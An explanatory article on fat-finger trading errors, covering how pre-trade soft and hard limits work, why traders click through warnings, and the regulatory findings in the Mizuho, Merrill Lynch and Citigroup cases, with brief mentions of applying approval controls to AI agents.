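# Overridden warnings and confirmation fatigue in fat-finger trading errors

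## How an order is checked before it reaches the market

A fat-finger error is a mistake in entering an order on a financial market, such as a wrong quantity or price, or a figure typed into the wrong field. Trading firms use automatic checks to catch such mistakes, and some of these checks produce a warning that a person can dismiss. In December 2005 Mizuho Securities, a Tokyo broker, sold far more shares of a newly listed company than the company had issued. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London who meant to place a US$58m sell order dismissed several hundred warnings, and exchanges across Europe carried out US$1.4bn of sales.

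Regulators and courts have examined how people treated the warnings in such cases, and researchers have studied the same behaviour in laboratory experiments. Their findings may also be relevant to the newer job of approving or refusing the actions of an AI agent, which is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or placing orders, to pursue a goal someone has set.

### Types of entry error

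Three months after Mizuho's order, a working group of Japanese brokers and exchanges sorted past mistakes into five types in the Japan Securities Dealers Association's *誤発注の再発防止に向けた適切な受発注管理のあり方について（中間整理）* (2006), an interim paper on how to prevent a repeat:

- **Wrong price or quantity.** Someone misreads a figure, slips a digit, or types the price into the quantity field and the quantity into the price field.
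- **Wrong stock.** A colleague passes on an order for "XYZ Trading" as "XYZ", and the person at the terminal enters XYZ Financial Group. Mistyped stock codes have the same effect.
- **Buy for sell**, or the reverse.
- **Wrong market.** An order meant for Tokyo goes to Osaka, where the same stock also trades.
- **System fault.** The trader enters the order correctly and the software garbles it. If the digits shift between the firm's entry system and its link to the exchange, stock code 5401 can leave the building as 4010.

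A check on size can catch only some of these errors. An order to buy 1,000 shares that should have been a sell order looks ordinary. Stock codes get garbled after the trader has finished typing, so a warning on the trader's screen comes too early to help. Most of the checks below target wrong prices and quantities, where one slip can multiply an order many times over.

### The path of one order

If a trader wants to sell 200,000 shares that trade at US$50 each, the order's notional value, meaning its total market value, is US$10m. Traders also judge an order's size against average daily volume, the number of the company's shares that usually change hands in a day. If that volume is one million shares, the order is 20 per cent of it.

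The trader types the order into an order management system, software that compares the order with a set of thresholds before sending it on for execution. Regulators call these comparisons pre-trade controls. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2024) describes them as checks at order entry that limit and prevent the sending of erroneous orders.

The thresholds are either soft or hard limits. An order that crosses a soft limit triggers a warning, which the trader or an authorised colleague can override. The system refuses any order that crosses a hard limit, and the trader cannot override the refusal. UK regulators use the terms "soft block" and "hard block". An override means letting an order proceed despite a warning or a block.

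Suppose the trader accidentally types an extra zero and enters the order as 2,000,000 shares. The table compares the intended and mistaken orders with limits that one Citigroup desk in London applied to single orders in May 2022. *Final Notice* (2024), which sets out the case against the bank by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK markets regulator, is the source of the figures.

| Measure | Intended order | Order with extra zero | Soft limit | Hard limit |
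|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notional value | US$10m | US$100m | US$50m | US$2bn |
| Share of average daily volume | 20% | 200% | 30% | None for orders bound for the bank's execution algorithm |

The mistyped order exceeds both soft limits but is far below the hard one, so whether it reaches the market depends on how the trader responds to the warning. The gap between the soft and hard limits is partly deliberate. The Japanese working group wanted each firm to set its hard limit at a level that normal orders almost never reach, and its soft limit at one they reach occasionally. A tenfold error on a mid-sized order will often fall between the two.

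ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) describes hard limits as compulsory for firms that trade by algorithm and soft limits as strongly recommended. It allows a trader to override a soft limit without anyone else's approval, whereas the Japan Securities Dealers Association asked for a manager's approval before any order exceeding a soft limit was sent.

How the software computes an order's value matters as much as the limit it is checked against. Many orders carry a limit price, the worst price the trader will accept. If a trader means to sell 10 shares at ¥5,000 but enters 5,000 shares at ¥10, price times quantity is ¥50,000 either way, so a value check based on the typed price cannot detect the swap. At the market price of ¥5,000, the mistaken order is worth ¥25m. The Japanese working group therefore advised firms to multiply the quantity by a market price,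 such as the previous day's close, rather than the typed price. A separate check, the price tolerance, compares the typed price with the market price and rejects the order if they differ too much.

After the limit checks, the trader may see a confirmation dialog, a window where the user must confirm an action before the software carries it out. Unlike a limit warning, which appears only when an order crosses a threshold, a confirmation dialog can appear for every order. Citigroup's dialog showed the number of orders in the batch and their total value, above an "OK" button.

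Some firms require someone other than the person who entered an order to approve it. Under the Japanese scheme, each department that handles orders has at least one manager with this power, who may delegate it to anyone except the person placing the order. Before approving, the manager is supposed to check the client's credit and the number of shares the company has issued, which would reveal an order to sell more shares than exist.

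A large order rarely goes to the exchange whole, because its arrival would push the price against the seller. An execution algorithm divides it into pieces and releases them over minutes or hours. FIA's *Order Handling Risk Management Recommendations for Executing Brokers* (2012), from the futures industry's trade association, calls the original the parent order and the pieces child orders. It recommends checks at three points:

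1. Before the algorithm starts, a limit on the size of the parent order.
2. While it runs, a comparison of the order's size with average daily volume and with the time allowed for the trade, along with checks on how far the market has moved.
3. As each child order leaves, a last look at its size and price.

That last check examines each piece on its own. If the algorithm splits the mistyped order into 400 pieces, each is a sale of 5,000 shares worth US$250,000, which would alarm nobody. ESMA therefore regards checks on child orders alone as inadequate. It expects firms to check the parent order too, and to keep a running total of the child orders in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop and sells more than the parent order contained.

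The child orders then pass through a router, which picks an exchange for each. From there they go through the firm's gateway, the last machine under its control. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which covered ten firms trading on their own account, found that many ran checks on an internal server, which prevented orders that failed from leaving the gateway. When a client trades through a broker, the broker also applies its own limits.

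Exchanges also limit order size. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024) treats the exchange's maximum order size as a secondary control. This limit applies to all participants in a product, and FIA warns against setting it too tightly, so it cannot reflect what is normal for one trader. The Japanese working group asked exchanges to refuse any single order for more than 30 per cent of a company's listed shares. For orders above 5 per cent, it wanted the exchange to check with the broker and, if the order was a mistake, halt trading in the stock where necessary.

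After release, staff and software monitor the order as it trades. The software can suspend child orders, for example when the share price has moved by more than a set percentage since the parent order arrived, and staff then decide whether to resume them. ESMA expects both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function that does not answer to the trader to monitor the order. Either can cancel it if they think it is wrong, but cancellation withdraws only the part that has not yet traded. Slicing a sale into small orders spread over a day leaves more time to notice an error. A kill switch, which FIA regards as a last resort, stops all of a participant's trading and typically cancels its open orders.

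### Why firms let people override a limit

The objection to making every limit hard is that large orders are often exactly what the client wants. In Global Trading's *Keeping Risk at Bay*, an interview with three bank executives about new industry guidelines for electronic orders, Neal Goldstein of Nomura expected brokers to pause questionable orders a couple of times a day, mainly in thinly traded shares. He added that orders that are large relative to average daily volume are far more common than orders with an accidental extra zero. John Goeller of Bank of America Merrill Lynch said that after a pause, a sales trader at the broker assesses the risk, then either sends the order on or calls the client. These are practitioners' impressions, not counts, but they explain why some limits only pause an order. If most orders that cross a threshold are genuine, a hard limit at that level would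 mostly turn away good business.

Rejecting an order that contains no error can also cause a loss. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the parallel case that the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority brought against Citigroup, describes an example from May 2018. A client was moving its holdings to Citigroup from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares of one company at the same closing price. The quantity was intended, although it was one and a half times the average daily volume. The exchange correctly rejected both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20m. Citigroup's staff noticed that the purchase had been rejected, split it in two and got the first 2,000,000 shares into the closing auction. They did not notice that the sale had also been rejected until the auction was over. The unmatched purchase drove up the closing price, the price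 fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost US$2.7m. The firm later accepted that better software would have avoided this by splitting the orders beforehand.

In *Standardized Guidelines for Risk Management*, an online discussion of the same industry guidelines, Harris argued that nobody who submits an electronic order would prefer a pause to a rejection. The sender of a rejected order knows where it stands, but a paused order needs handling outside the normal electronic channel, which brings risks that Harris thought the guidelines ignored. A reply pointed out that the guidelines concerned orders that already receive some human attention. The disagreement narrows once the type of order is specified. Both Goldstein and Goeller would reject high-frequency orders outright, since these are small and lose their purpose within moments. For a large order that will take hours to execute, a few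 minutes' delay makes little difference, and a phone call may settle the matter.

The price of this flexibility is that people will see warnings about orders they fully intend to send.

### Three ways a warning fails

When a trader overrides a warning and the order turns out to be wrong, "ignored the warning" can describe any of three different failures. Citigroup's record contains an example of each.

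The person may not have seen the warning. In the 2018 episode, the notice that the exchange had refused the sale was in the monitoring system while staff dealt with the purchase. The system did not rank alerts by size or urgency, so staff worked through them in sequence. A person can also miss a warning that is below the visible part of a list.

A person may also see a warning and not understand it. In 2022 Citigroup's software could not get the prices it needed to calculate the total value of a batch of orders, which the bank called the wave notional. The warning read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." A trader who read this would learn that a calculation had failed, but not that the batch was thousands of times too large. The warning was also at the bottom of a long list, so the trader would have had to scroll down to find it.

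A person may also understand the warning but judge it to be a false alarm. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk sent a batch of orders and received a message that some of them would carry a client's price limit. The trader closed it and carried on, later explaining that traders often got this message because of problems with market data and limit prices. This time the message was accurate, because a software update had attached price limits to orders that should have had none. The firm suffered a minor loss. The PRA does not establish whether the trader considered the message and dismissed it, or closed it without taking it in.

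A better layout can help when traders don't see a warning, and plainer wording can help when they don't understand it. Neither will change the behavior of traders who have read the warning correctly many times and found nothing wrong with their orders. That requires fewer false alarms. A log of overrides is a poor guide to which remedy a firm needs, because it records the same click in every case.

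Habituation is the decline in a person's response to a stimulus that recurs without consequence. It requires no decision, so someone can look straight at a familiar window and not register what is in it. *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design*, by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that Citigroup's interface may have had a similar effect, training traders to override warnings without reading them.

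Confirmation fatigue, or approval fatigue, means approving requests with little or no review because there are many of them and nearly all are harmless. Unlike habituation, it can involve a choice, because a busy person may understand a request and still decide that checking it is not worth the time.

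## Setting limits: how often a warning fires and how often it is right

The number of harmless warnings a trader sees depends largely on where the firm sets its soft limits. Lowering a limit flags more mistakes but also more correct orders. Genuine large orders and mistaken ones overlap in size, so no limit separates them completely.

### The arithmetic of rare errors

Predictive value is the share of warnings that point to a real error:

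predictive value = warnings on mistaken orders ÷ all warnings

The same quantity follows from three rates. Let *e* be the share of orders that contain an error, *c* the share of those errors that the limit catches, and *f* the share of good orders on which it fires. Then:

predictive value = (*e* × *c*) ÷ (*e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*)

The figures below are hypothetical. Traders at a firm enter 1,000,000 orders, and 20 of these contain a gross error such as an extra zero. The firm is choosing between a tight soft limit and a loose one.

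| | Tight limit | Loose limit |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 20 | 19 | 14 |
| Warnings on good orders | 10,000 | 100 |
| All warnings | 10,019 | 114 |
| Predictive value | 0.19%, or 1 in 527 | 12.3%, or about 1 in 8 |
| Share of warnings that traders heed (assumed) | 10% | 80% |
| Errors stopped | about 2 | about 11 |

For the tight limit, *e* is 0.00002, *c* is 0.95 and *f* is almost exactly 0.01. The limit catches 95 per cent of errors and leaves 99 per cent of good orders alone, yet 526 out of every 527 warnings are false alarms, because good orders outnumber mistaken ones by about 50,000 to one. In a million orders, the 19 correct warnings are easy to miss among about 10,000 false ones.

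Catching more errors barely changes how often a warning is right. A limit that caught all 20 errors and still fired on 10,000 good orders would be right once in 501 warnings. Halving the tight limit's false alarms helps more, making one warning in 264 right. For half of its warnings to be right, the tight limit could fire on only 19 good orders in the million.

A warning stops an error only if the trader heeds it, which in the example means checking the order and correcting it if it is wrong. Each check takes two minutes. If traders heed 10 per cent of the tight limit's warnings, they spend 33 hours on checks and stop about 2 of the 19 errors it flags. If they heed 80 per cent of the loose limit's warnings, they spend 3 hours and stop about 11 of the 14 it flags.

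The result depends on the two heeding rates, which are assumptions. If traders heeded both limits' warnings equally often, the tight limit would stop more errors at any rate of heeding. If they heed 80 per cent of the loose limit's warnings, the tight limit stops as many errors once they heed 59 per cent of its warnings. The case for the loose limit therefore depends on attention falling steeply as false alarms multiply, and only evidence about how people respond to warnings can settle whether it does.

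The example also assumes that traders heed true and false warnings equally often. A trader may well check an order that is a thousand times the usual size, even after a morning of false alarms. If so, the tight limit would stop more than 2 errors. The example further assumes that every check finds the error if there is one, and that no later control, such as a hard limit or the exchange's own maximum, would have stopped the order.

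Counting every error equally is another simplification, and it favours the tight limit. If both limits measure size in the same way, the five errors that only the tight limit catches are smaller than the 14 that both catch, so missing those five probably costs less than their number suggests.

A firm can sometimes reduce both false alarms and missed errors by setting limits as a percentage of a stock's average daily volume. A fixed limit of 100,000 shares will fire often on a stock that trades 50 million shares a day, yet it permits an order for five days' volume in a stock that trades 20,000. A percentage limit fires less often on the first stock and catches more errors in the second.

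Turning the loose limit into a hard one would stop all 14 errors, at the price of refusing 100 good orders.

### Merrill Lynch: limits too high to work

A hard limit can be set too high to stop mistakes. In September 2016 Merrill Lynch, a brokerage owned by Bank of America, agreed to pay US$12.5m to settle such a case with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) reports that the firm applied a limit of 5 million shares per order to a stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day. A single order could therefore equal about 63 days of normal trading. A trader who meant to sell 7,900 shares but typed 790,000 would still have been far below the limit.

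SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a lawyer's summary of the SEC's order, describes four checks on the number of shares, the order's value, its limit price and whether it duplicated another order. All four were hard blocks, and senior managers of the business units chose many of the thresholds. In July 2011, most orders from the unit that traded shares for institutions had a maximum value of US$250m and a maximum size of between 5 million and 25 million shares. The order with an extra zero in the earlier example, for 2,000,000 shares worth US$100m, would have passed both limits.

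The SEC counted at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014. On 22 April 2013 one order pushed Google's share price down nearly 3 per cent in less than a second. On 17 May Anadarko Petroleum's price dropped 99 per cent and recovered within seconds.

Two of the errors that SEC Actions describes were in how an order was executed, not in its quantity. In September 2012 a client wanted an order for 200,000 shares of Tyco International spread over the day, but a trader mistakenly sent it for immediate execution. The price rose 4 per cent in under two seconds. In April 2013 the firm used the wrong algorithm for an order to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys, and the price fell by more than 99 per cent, also in under two seconds.

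Whether an order is too large depends on how fast it will trade. A limit of 50,000 shares on immediate orders would have stopped both mistakes, but the same limit on day-long orders would have blocked what the Tyco client had asked for.

According to SEC Actions, Merrill Lynch's periodic reviews concluded that its controls were functioning as expected, but never assessed whether thresholds that high were effective. A block at 5 million shares passes such a review as long as it rejects an order for 5,000,001. A lack of alerts would not have revealed the problem either, since it could mean that traders were making no mistakes or that the limit was too high to catch them.

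After the SEC began its investigation, the firm cut the limits on some trading strategies from 25 million shares to 50,000. The SEC does not report how many valid orders the new limits blocked. The case is good evidence that the old limits were ineffective, but it does not show what the best limit would be.

### What the rules demand and what they leave to firms

The SEC brought the case under Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. A note by the law firm Kramer Levin, *Broker-Dealer Agrees to $12.5M Penalty for Ineffective Trading Controls*, dates the rule to November 2010. It applies to brokers that have direct access to a market or provide it to others. Their controls must be "reasonably designed to prevent the entry of erroneous or unintended orders" that might endanger the broker, other participants or the market, according to *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million*,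 an announcement of a parallel case.

That standard doesn't specify a number, so a broker chooses its own limits and must be able to defend them as reasonable for its business. The rule also requires the chief executive to certify compliance every year, and the SEC found that Merrill Lynch breached this requirement in 2013 and 2014.

The EU's rules are more specific about which checks a firm needs. MiFID II, its main law on investment firms, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have appropriate trading thresholds and to prevent incorrect orders, as A&O Shearman's *ESMA announces intention to publish guidance* summarises it. A supplementary regulation, RTS 6, specifies the controls. ESMA's 2026 briefing lists five:

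- price collars, or price tolerances;
- a maximum order value;
- a maximum order volume;
- a maximum number of messages to the trading venue;
- a throttle on strategies that execute repeatedly without human involvement.

The first three deal most directly with typing errors. The last two mainly restrain software that has run out of control.

ESMA considers a firm to be trading by algorithm if a computer determines an order's timing, price or quantity, even when a trader must authorise the order before it is sent. RTS 6 therefore requires such a firm to have automatic limits. Firms that trade entirely by hand fall outside RTS 6, but ESMA still expects them to have controls against erroneous orders under their general duty to manage risk.

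Firms set their own limits. ESMA tells them to consider the type of trading, the instrument, the venue, price levels, liquidity, volatility and how much risk they are willing to bear. It also tells them to document their method and base it on quantitative data. For hard limits, the trading, risk management and compliance functions should all take part. Involving all three guards against the arrangement at Merrill Lynch, where managers of the businesses that generated the orders chose many of the limits on those orders.

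ESMA bans everyone on the trading desk from overriding hard limits, even with another person's consent. Changing the parameters requires a thorough review involving risk management and compliance. ESMA also says traders should not be able to bypass a hard block by splitting the order.

That last prohibition conflicts with an ordinary habit, which Citigroup's staff followed with a genuine order in 2018. RTS 6 does recognise that a firm may still want to send an order that has breached a limit. ESMA expects written procedures for such cases, with follow-up in proportion to the potential disruption.

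Firms have much more discretion over soft limits. ESMA wants soft-limit alerts to go to the staff who monitor trading as well as to the trader. If several soft blocks fire, the monitoring staff should check for unusual activity. Ideally, risk management and compliance help set the thresholds, but ESMA also allows a desk or an individual trader to set them after suitable training.

Traders who set their own thresholds can remove false alarms that a distant risk department would never notice, because they know which warnings waste their time. But they also have a reason to raise the threshold just to avoid interruptions. A firm needs data on the errors that the old threshold caught to tell whether raising it removed only false alarms.

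ESMA recommends that overriding a soft limit require active input, such as entering the order's parameters again. Retyping a quantity can expose an extra zero that clicking "OK" would not, provided the trader works from the original instruction and does not copy the number on the screen. Retyping also takes longer. In the worked example, traders would re-enter 114 orders with the loose limit and more than 10,000 with the tight one. Nearly all of those 10,000 would be correct, so traders would have good reason to retype them mechanically.

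RTS 6 binds firms, but ESMA describes the briefing as a non-binding tool for national regulators. The briefing does not require firms that depart from it to explain why.

Hogan Lovells' *FCA publishes observations following a multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* says the FCA used the UK's own version of RTS 6 as the standard for its 2025 review. The FCA says that firms must have adequate controls before and after trading, at appropriate levels, and policies that name the people responsible for them. Like its US and EU counterparts, it leaves each firm to choose its own limits. Grant Thornton's *Firms urged to act as FCA review reveals shortfalls in algo trading* describes a separate PRA statement, SS5/18, as setting out prudential and operational expectations.

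### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

The crash that followed Citigroup's mistaken order in May 2022 led European regulators to examine these controls more closely. ESMA and national regulators first sent questionnaires to a sample of firms. In 2024 they began a coordinated review of how firms calibrated their checks and used hard and soft blocks.

ESMA announced the outcome of its common supervisory action on pre-trade controls in July 2025. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most firms had built these controls into their trading and risk management, but that their practices often diverged and were not always robust. ESMA responded with its February 2026 briefing. Neither the announcement nor the briefing gives the number of firms with weak limits, so the finding shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

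The FCA's review of ten firms was more favourable. It found that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls, in most cases calibrated to the type of algorithm and the asset class. But some firms had not clearly defined or documented who owned the controls, and some compliance staff had little oversight of them and a weak grasp of how they worked. Such staff would struggle to argue that a limit is too high, even if they could confirm that it exists.

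The FCA obtained formal attestations from two firms to make sure they made progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

The two verdicts may differ partly because of who was in the sample. The FCA reviewed firms that trade on their own account, often with software they wrote themselves. It relied on the firms' self-assessments and supporting documents, a data request and meetings. A bank trader who types in a client's basket and faces a list of warnings works in a different setting. The review does not discuss soft limits or how often traders override them, so its good marks for pre-trade controls are weak evidence of whether people read warnings.

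The FCA found that at some firms a small number of staff had to investigate and close a large number of alerts about possible market abuse, which it described as a significant pressure on resources. Some firms had a random sample of closed alerts re-examined. These alerts concern suspicious trading rather than typing errors, but the same check would work for overridden order warnings. Reviewing even a few dozen would show whether traders had good reason to dismiss them.

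The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's own regulator, publishes the faults it finds in its examinations each year. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) shows that the failings in the Merrill Lynch case persist. Some brokers set limits that were unreasonable for their business, or kept no documents to justify them. Some ignored how much of a security normally trades and how long the market takes to regain enough buyers and sellers after a large order.

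Other brokers let an exchange or outside trading system set the thresholds without their involvement. Some exempted whole types of order from their price checks, including closing-auction orders with a price limit. FINRA does not say how many brokers had each fault.

FINRA also criticises how some brokers changed limits during the trading day. They raised credit or capital thresholds without requiring approval or recording a reason, and had no adequate procedure for returning temporary increases to their earlier values. Each increase may suit the client who needed it that morning, but if nobody reverses it, the next mistaken order is checked against the higher limit. A sensible limit can become useless this way without anybody deciding that it should.

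FINRA goes further than the FCA's review on soft blocks. The practices it considers effective include written steps for handling an order that triggers a soft block and a requirement that staff record their findings and their reason for releasing the order. A supervisor then reviews those reasons separately, and the firm uses the results when it assesses its controls. FINRA presents these as examples of good practice, not rules.

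Requiring written reasons has the same problem as requiring retyping. A trader can write a thoughtful explanation for each of 100 releases a year, but one who has to write 10,000 will soon start pasting in the same phrase. The supervisor then has complete records that contain almost no information. FINRA's approach therefore works best where the limit is already well calibrated.

FINRA's 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026, suggests safeguards for AI agents that include blocking their access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). That would work as a hard limit on what an agent can do.

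### Measuring a limit once it is in use

ESMA expects firms to count how often each control fires over a set period and to use the counts when they revise their limits. The counts show how much interruption each limit causes. To learn how often a limit is right, the firm must also record what happened to each order, including whether the warning led someone to find a real mistake. To estimate the share of errors caught, it also needs to count the mistakes that produced no warning, which it discovers later through cancelled trades, complaints or losses.

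The override rate is a poor substitute for these records. Under the tight limit in the worked example, a trader who judged every warning correctly would override 10,000 out of 10,019, or 99.8 per cent. A trader who clicked through every warning would override 100 per cent. A manager could hardly use those rates to tell the two traders apart, although the careful one would have stopped 19 errors and the careless one none. Under the loose limit, the careful trader would override 88 per cent of warnings, which is noticeably different from 100 per cent.

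A firm with good records can estimate its false-alarm rate precisely from hundreds of thousands of good orders, but real errors are so rare that its estimate of the share caught may rest on a handful of cases. If a limit caught 14 of the only 20 errors on record, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 48 to 85 per cent. Two limits that differ considerably in quality could therefore produce the same record for years.

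Firms can get round the shortage by testing limits with artificial errors. FINRA recommends analysing whether limits would stop erroneous orders in different scenarios, such as a large order in a thinly traded or high-priced security. A firm could take a month of genuine orders, make a copy with every quantity multiplied by ten, and run both sets through a proposed limit. This would show the false-alarm rate on genuine orders and the share of tenfold errors caught.

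The firm would have to repeat the exercise as markets change. ESMA requires tests before a control goes live, after a major change to the algorithm that contains it, and after an event or market shift that casts doubt on the control. ESMA also considers it good practice to measure the market impact of orders during the day and adjust the limits accordingly. Firms that use trading signals from advanced AI should account for the risks of those signals when they design their controls.

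Replaying old orders with a different threshold can show how many warnings would have fired and how many of those would have involved real errors, but not how traders would have responded, because no trader sees the warnings in a replay.

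## Citigroup, May 2022: 711 warnings on one screen

Citigroup's mistaken sale is a rare case in which the public can learn how a trader responded to live warnings, because two UK regulators investigated it and published a timed account of the screens, clicks and alerts. The trader checked the order's value, received 711 warnings, was shown a total of about US$196bn, and still sent the order.

### The wrong field

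On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, Citigroup's London firm received a client's request to sell 24,800 lots of futures on the MSCI World Index, which tracks shares in many countries. A trader on the Delta One desk set out to hedge part of the bank's resulting exposure by selling European shares worth US$58m.

The trader planned to sell them as a basket, a group of orders for shares in different companies that are sent together. Traders could use an Excel add-in to work out a basket's contents, but it was unavailable that morning. At 08:54 the trader instead entered the trade directly in PTE, the desk's order management system, and chose a ready-made list of shares, the MSCI Europe index without its UK members.

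PTE had a "Notional" field for the basket's value in dollars and a "Quantity" field for the number of units of the index. Traders could fill in either one. This trader typed 58 million into "Quantity". One unit was worth US$7,684.40, so the correct quantity would have been about 7,550. According to the FCA, PTE created 349 orders across 13 countries with a total value of US$444bn, more than 7,600 times what the trader intended.

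The trader then checked the basket's size in a field called "Value at Benchmark", which multiplies the number of units by a reference price. For this price, PTE by default used the previous day's close from an external data feed. The feed was unavailable, so PTE used −1 as the price, and the field showed −58,000,000 when the true value was about US$444bn.

The trader had expected to see 58 million, and the "Quantity" box beside the field also contained 58,000,000. Linklaters presumes that the minus sign was easy to overlook. A trader might also think it indicated a sale. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader looked only at this field and clicked "Execute".

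The check had only repeated the number the trader typed. If the field had been blank or had read "no price", the trader could not have mistaken it for the expected figure. This makes it harder to blame the whole event on carelessness, because by the time the warnings appeared, the trader had checked the basket and had a reason, though a false one, to believe it was right.

### Two windows in 40 seconds

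At 08:56, PTE opened a window headed "Trade Limit Warning". It listed 711 messages in a single table, with 18 visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 messages about hard limits, leaving 646 about soft ones. Most of the soft warnings were for individual orders worth more than US$50m or exceeding 30 per cent of average daily volume.

The table shows the limits on baskets bound for Citigroup's execution algorithms, and the hard limits after the firm's repairs that month.

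| What the limit measured | Soft limit, 2 May | Hard limit, 2 May | Hard limit, 13 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total value of a basket | US$100m | None | US$4bn |
| Value of one order | US$50m | US$2bn | US$250m |
| Shares in one order | – | 200 million | 200 million |
| Order as a share of average daily volume | 30% | None | 95% |

Citigroup already had two of the missing hard limits elsewhere. Its New York Delta One desk had used a hard limit on basket value since May 2013, set at US$4bn by 2022, but the firm never extended it to the European version of PTE. In London, orders that bypassed the algorithms were already subject to the 95 per cent limit.

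The warning window offered two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", so a trader who wanted to send a genuine basket had to override every soft warning at once or cancel the whole basket. The Citigroup trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling through the list.

Because the market data was missing, the warning about the basket's total value also showed only a message that the figure could not be found. The same data failure had disabled both the field the trader relied on and the only warning that could have shown the mistake as a single number.

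Even so, the other messages were strong evidence of an error. Spread over 349 companies, the intended US$58m came to about US$166,000 per order, so no order should have been anywhere near US$50m. The regulators do not reproduce the 18 visible lines, but given what most of the list contained, reading one or two of them would probably have been enough to alert a trader who had the intended basket in mind.

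That casts doubt on an obvious remedy, making traders scroll to the end of the list before they can click. A trader who has not read the first 18 lines has little reason to read the next 693. Forced scrolling would have slowed this trader down, which might have helped, but it would also have slowed everyone whose warnings were harmless.

PTE then opened a second window, "Final Trade Confirmation". The hard limits had already removed some of the orders, and this window correctly showed the 291 that remained and their total value of about US$196bn. The trader clicked "OK".

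The orders began reaching the algorithms at 08:56:40. If the systems' clocks were synchronized, the trader dealt with both windows in no more than 40 seconds. Reading 711 messages at one per second would have taken almost 12 minutes.

The layout of the second window is harder to blame. It contained a short table with an accurate total, which was about 3,400 times the intended amount. The FCA does not reproduce the window, so the figure may have been less conspicuous than it looks in print, since a twelve-digit number is easier to misread than "US$196bn". Neither regulator lists the design of this window among the firm's failings.

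### What stopped most of the sale

The next table follows the basket through Citigroup's systems, using the FCA's figures. CitiSmart was the bank's algorithmic trading system.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| PTE created the basket | 349 | US$444bn |
| PTE's hard limits refused | 58 | US$248bn |
| PTE sent on to CitiSmart | 291 | US$196bn |
| CitiSmart did not accept | 7 | US$7bn |
| CitiSmart began to execute | 284 | US$189bn |
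| CitiSmart suspended during execution | 242 | US$163bn |
| Remained open without suspension | 42 | US$24.6bn |
| Exchanges carried out before cancellation | Parts of 283 | US$1.4bn |

Citigroup lost US$48m.

PTE's hard limits removed more than half of the basket's value even though the trader had clicked to proceed. But the limits applied to each order separately, so an order for US$1.9bn of one company's shares could pass even though it was worth 33 times the entire intended basket. CitiSmart did not accept seven orders, largely by luck, because data was missing and markets were closed for the holiday.

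The trader's choice of algorithm also limited the damage, because it spreads a sale over the day in line with the usual pattern of trading. In just under 14 minutes it sold less than 1 per cent of the US$189bn it had received, though this was still 24 times the total the trader had meant to sell.

Four automatic controls suspended orders as they traded. One halted sales of a company's shares if the price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised its threshold from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed the change until after the May 2022 error. At 15 per cent, the control suspended only eight orders, worth US$2.4bn. The FCA concluded that a 5 per cent threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold. FINRA later criticised US brokers for leaving similar temporary increases in place.

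The MSCI Europe index without the UK fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes. Markets fell by about 6.5 per cent in Denmark, 7 per cent in Finland and 8 per cent in Sweden, according to a statement by the exchange carried in Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*. Prices recovered after about seven minutes.

The trader first saw signs of the mistake at 09:07, while using a separate risk system to check a placeholder that a junior colleague had booked for the client's trade. The system should have shown a long position of US$1.075bn, which would gain value if share prices rose. Instead it showed a short position of US$800m, concentrated in Europe and growing quickly. The trader went back to PTE, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30.

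Both of the trader's own checks compared a number on a screen with the number they expected. The check in PTE missed the error because the wrong figure happened to match, but the one in the risk system caught it because that system calculated the bank's position independently of the faulty field.

### The teams watching the orders

Two other teams could have noticed the order before the trader did. The Algorithmic Service Desk, which normally monitored orders from the bank's own traders, was understaffed, with one post vacant for a year. Because of planned leave, it handed monitoring over at 08:48 to the Electronic Execution desk, which usually looked after clients' orders and did not ordinarily monitor suspensions of internal ones.

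Eight minutes later, CitiSmart generated 284 alerts in six seconds, one for each order, because every order exceeded US$25m. The alerts were for information only and did not hold up the orders. The PRA found that the monitoring screen showed that all of them came from one desk and one trader. The covering desk escalated neither these alerts nor the suspensions that followed.

Its staff did notice that the market was falling. They called trading desks inside the bank, checked newswires and answered clients' questions about the drop, but did not connect it to a Citigroup order. A senior manager told them the firm was involved after the trader had cancelled the order.

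Like the list in PTE, the alerts showed orders one at a time, although the mistake was most obvious in the total. A single alert that one trader was selling US$189bn of shares would have been much harder to miss than 284 alerts about orders above US$25m. After the failed auction trade of 2018, Citigroup had identified a need to rank the alerts in this monitoring system by value.

The other team, E-Trading Risk and Controls, watched for disorderly markets across all asset types. Its software received a selection of alerts and filtered out 226 of the 234 suspensions from the mistaken basket. Acting on the rest, the team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the cancellation, received no reply and followed up four hours later.

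Filtering here removed most of the evidence of how large the problem was, though it is a sensible response to an overload of alerts. Grouping the suspensions into one entry with their combined value would have kept the list short and still shown the scale of the problem.

Nasdaq tried to call the person registered as Citigroup's head of trading, who no longer held the post, and needed several calls to reach the right people. According to Finextra, Nasdaq learned the cause more than an hour after the order, and only because it had made enquiries itself.

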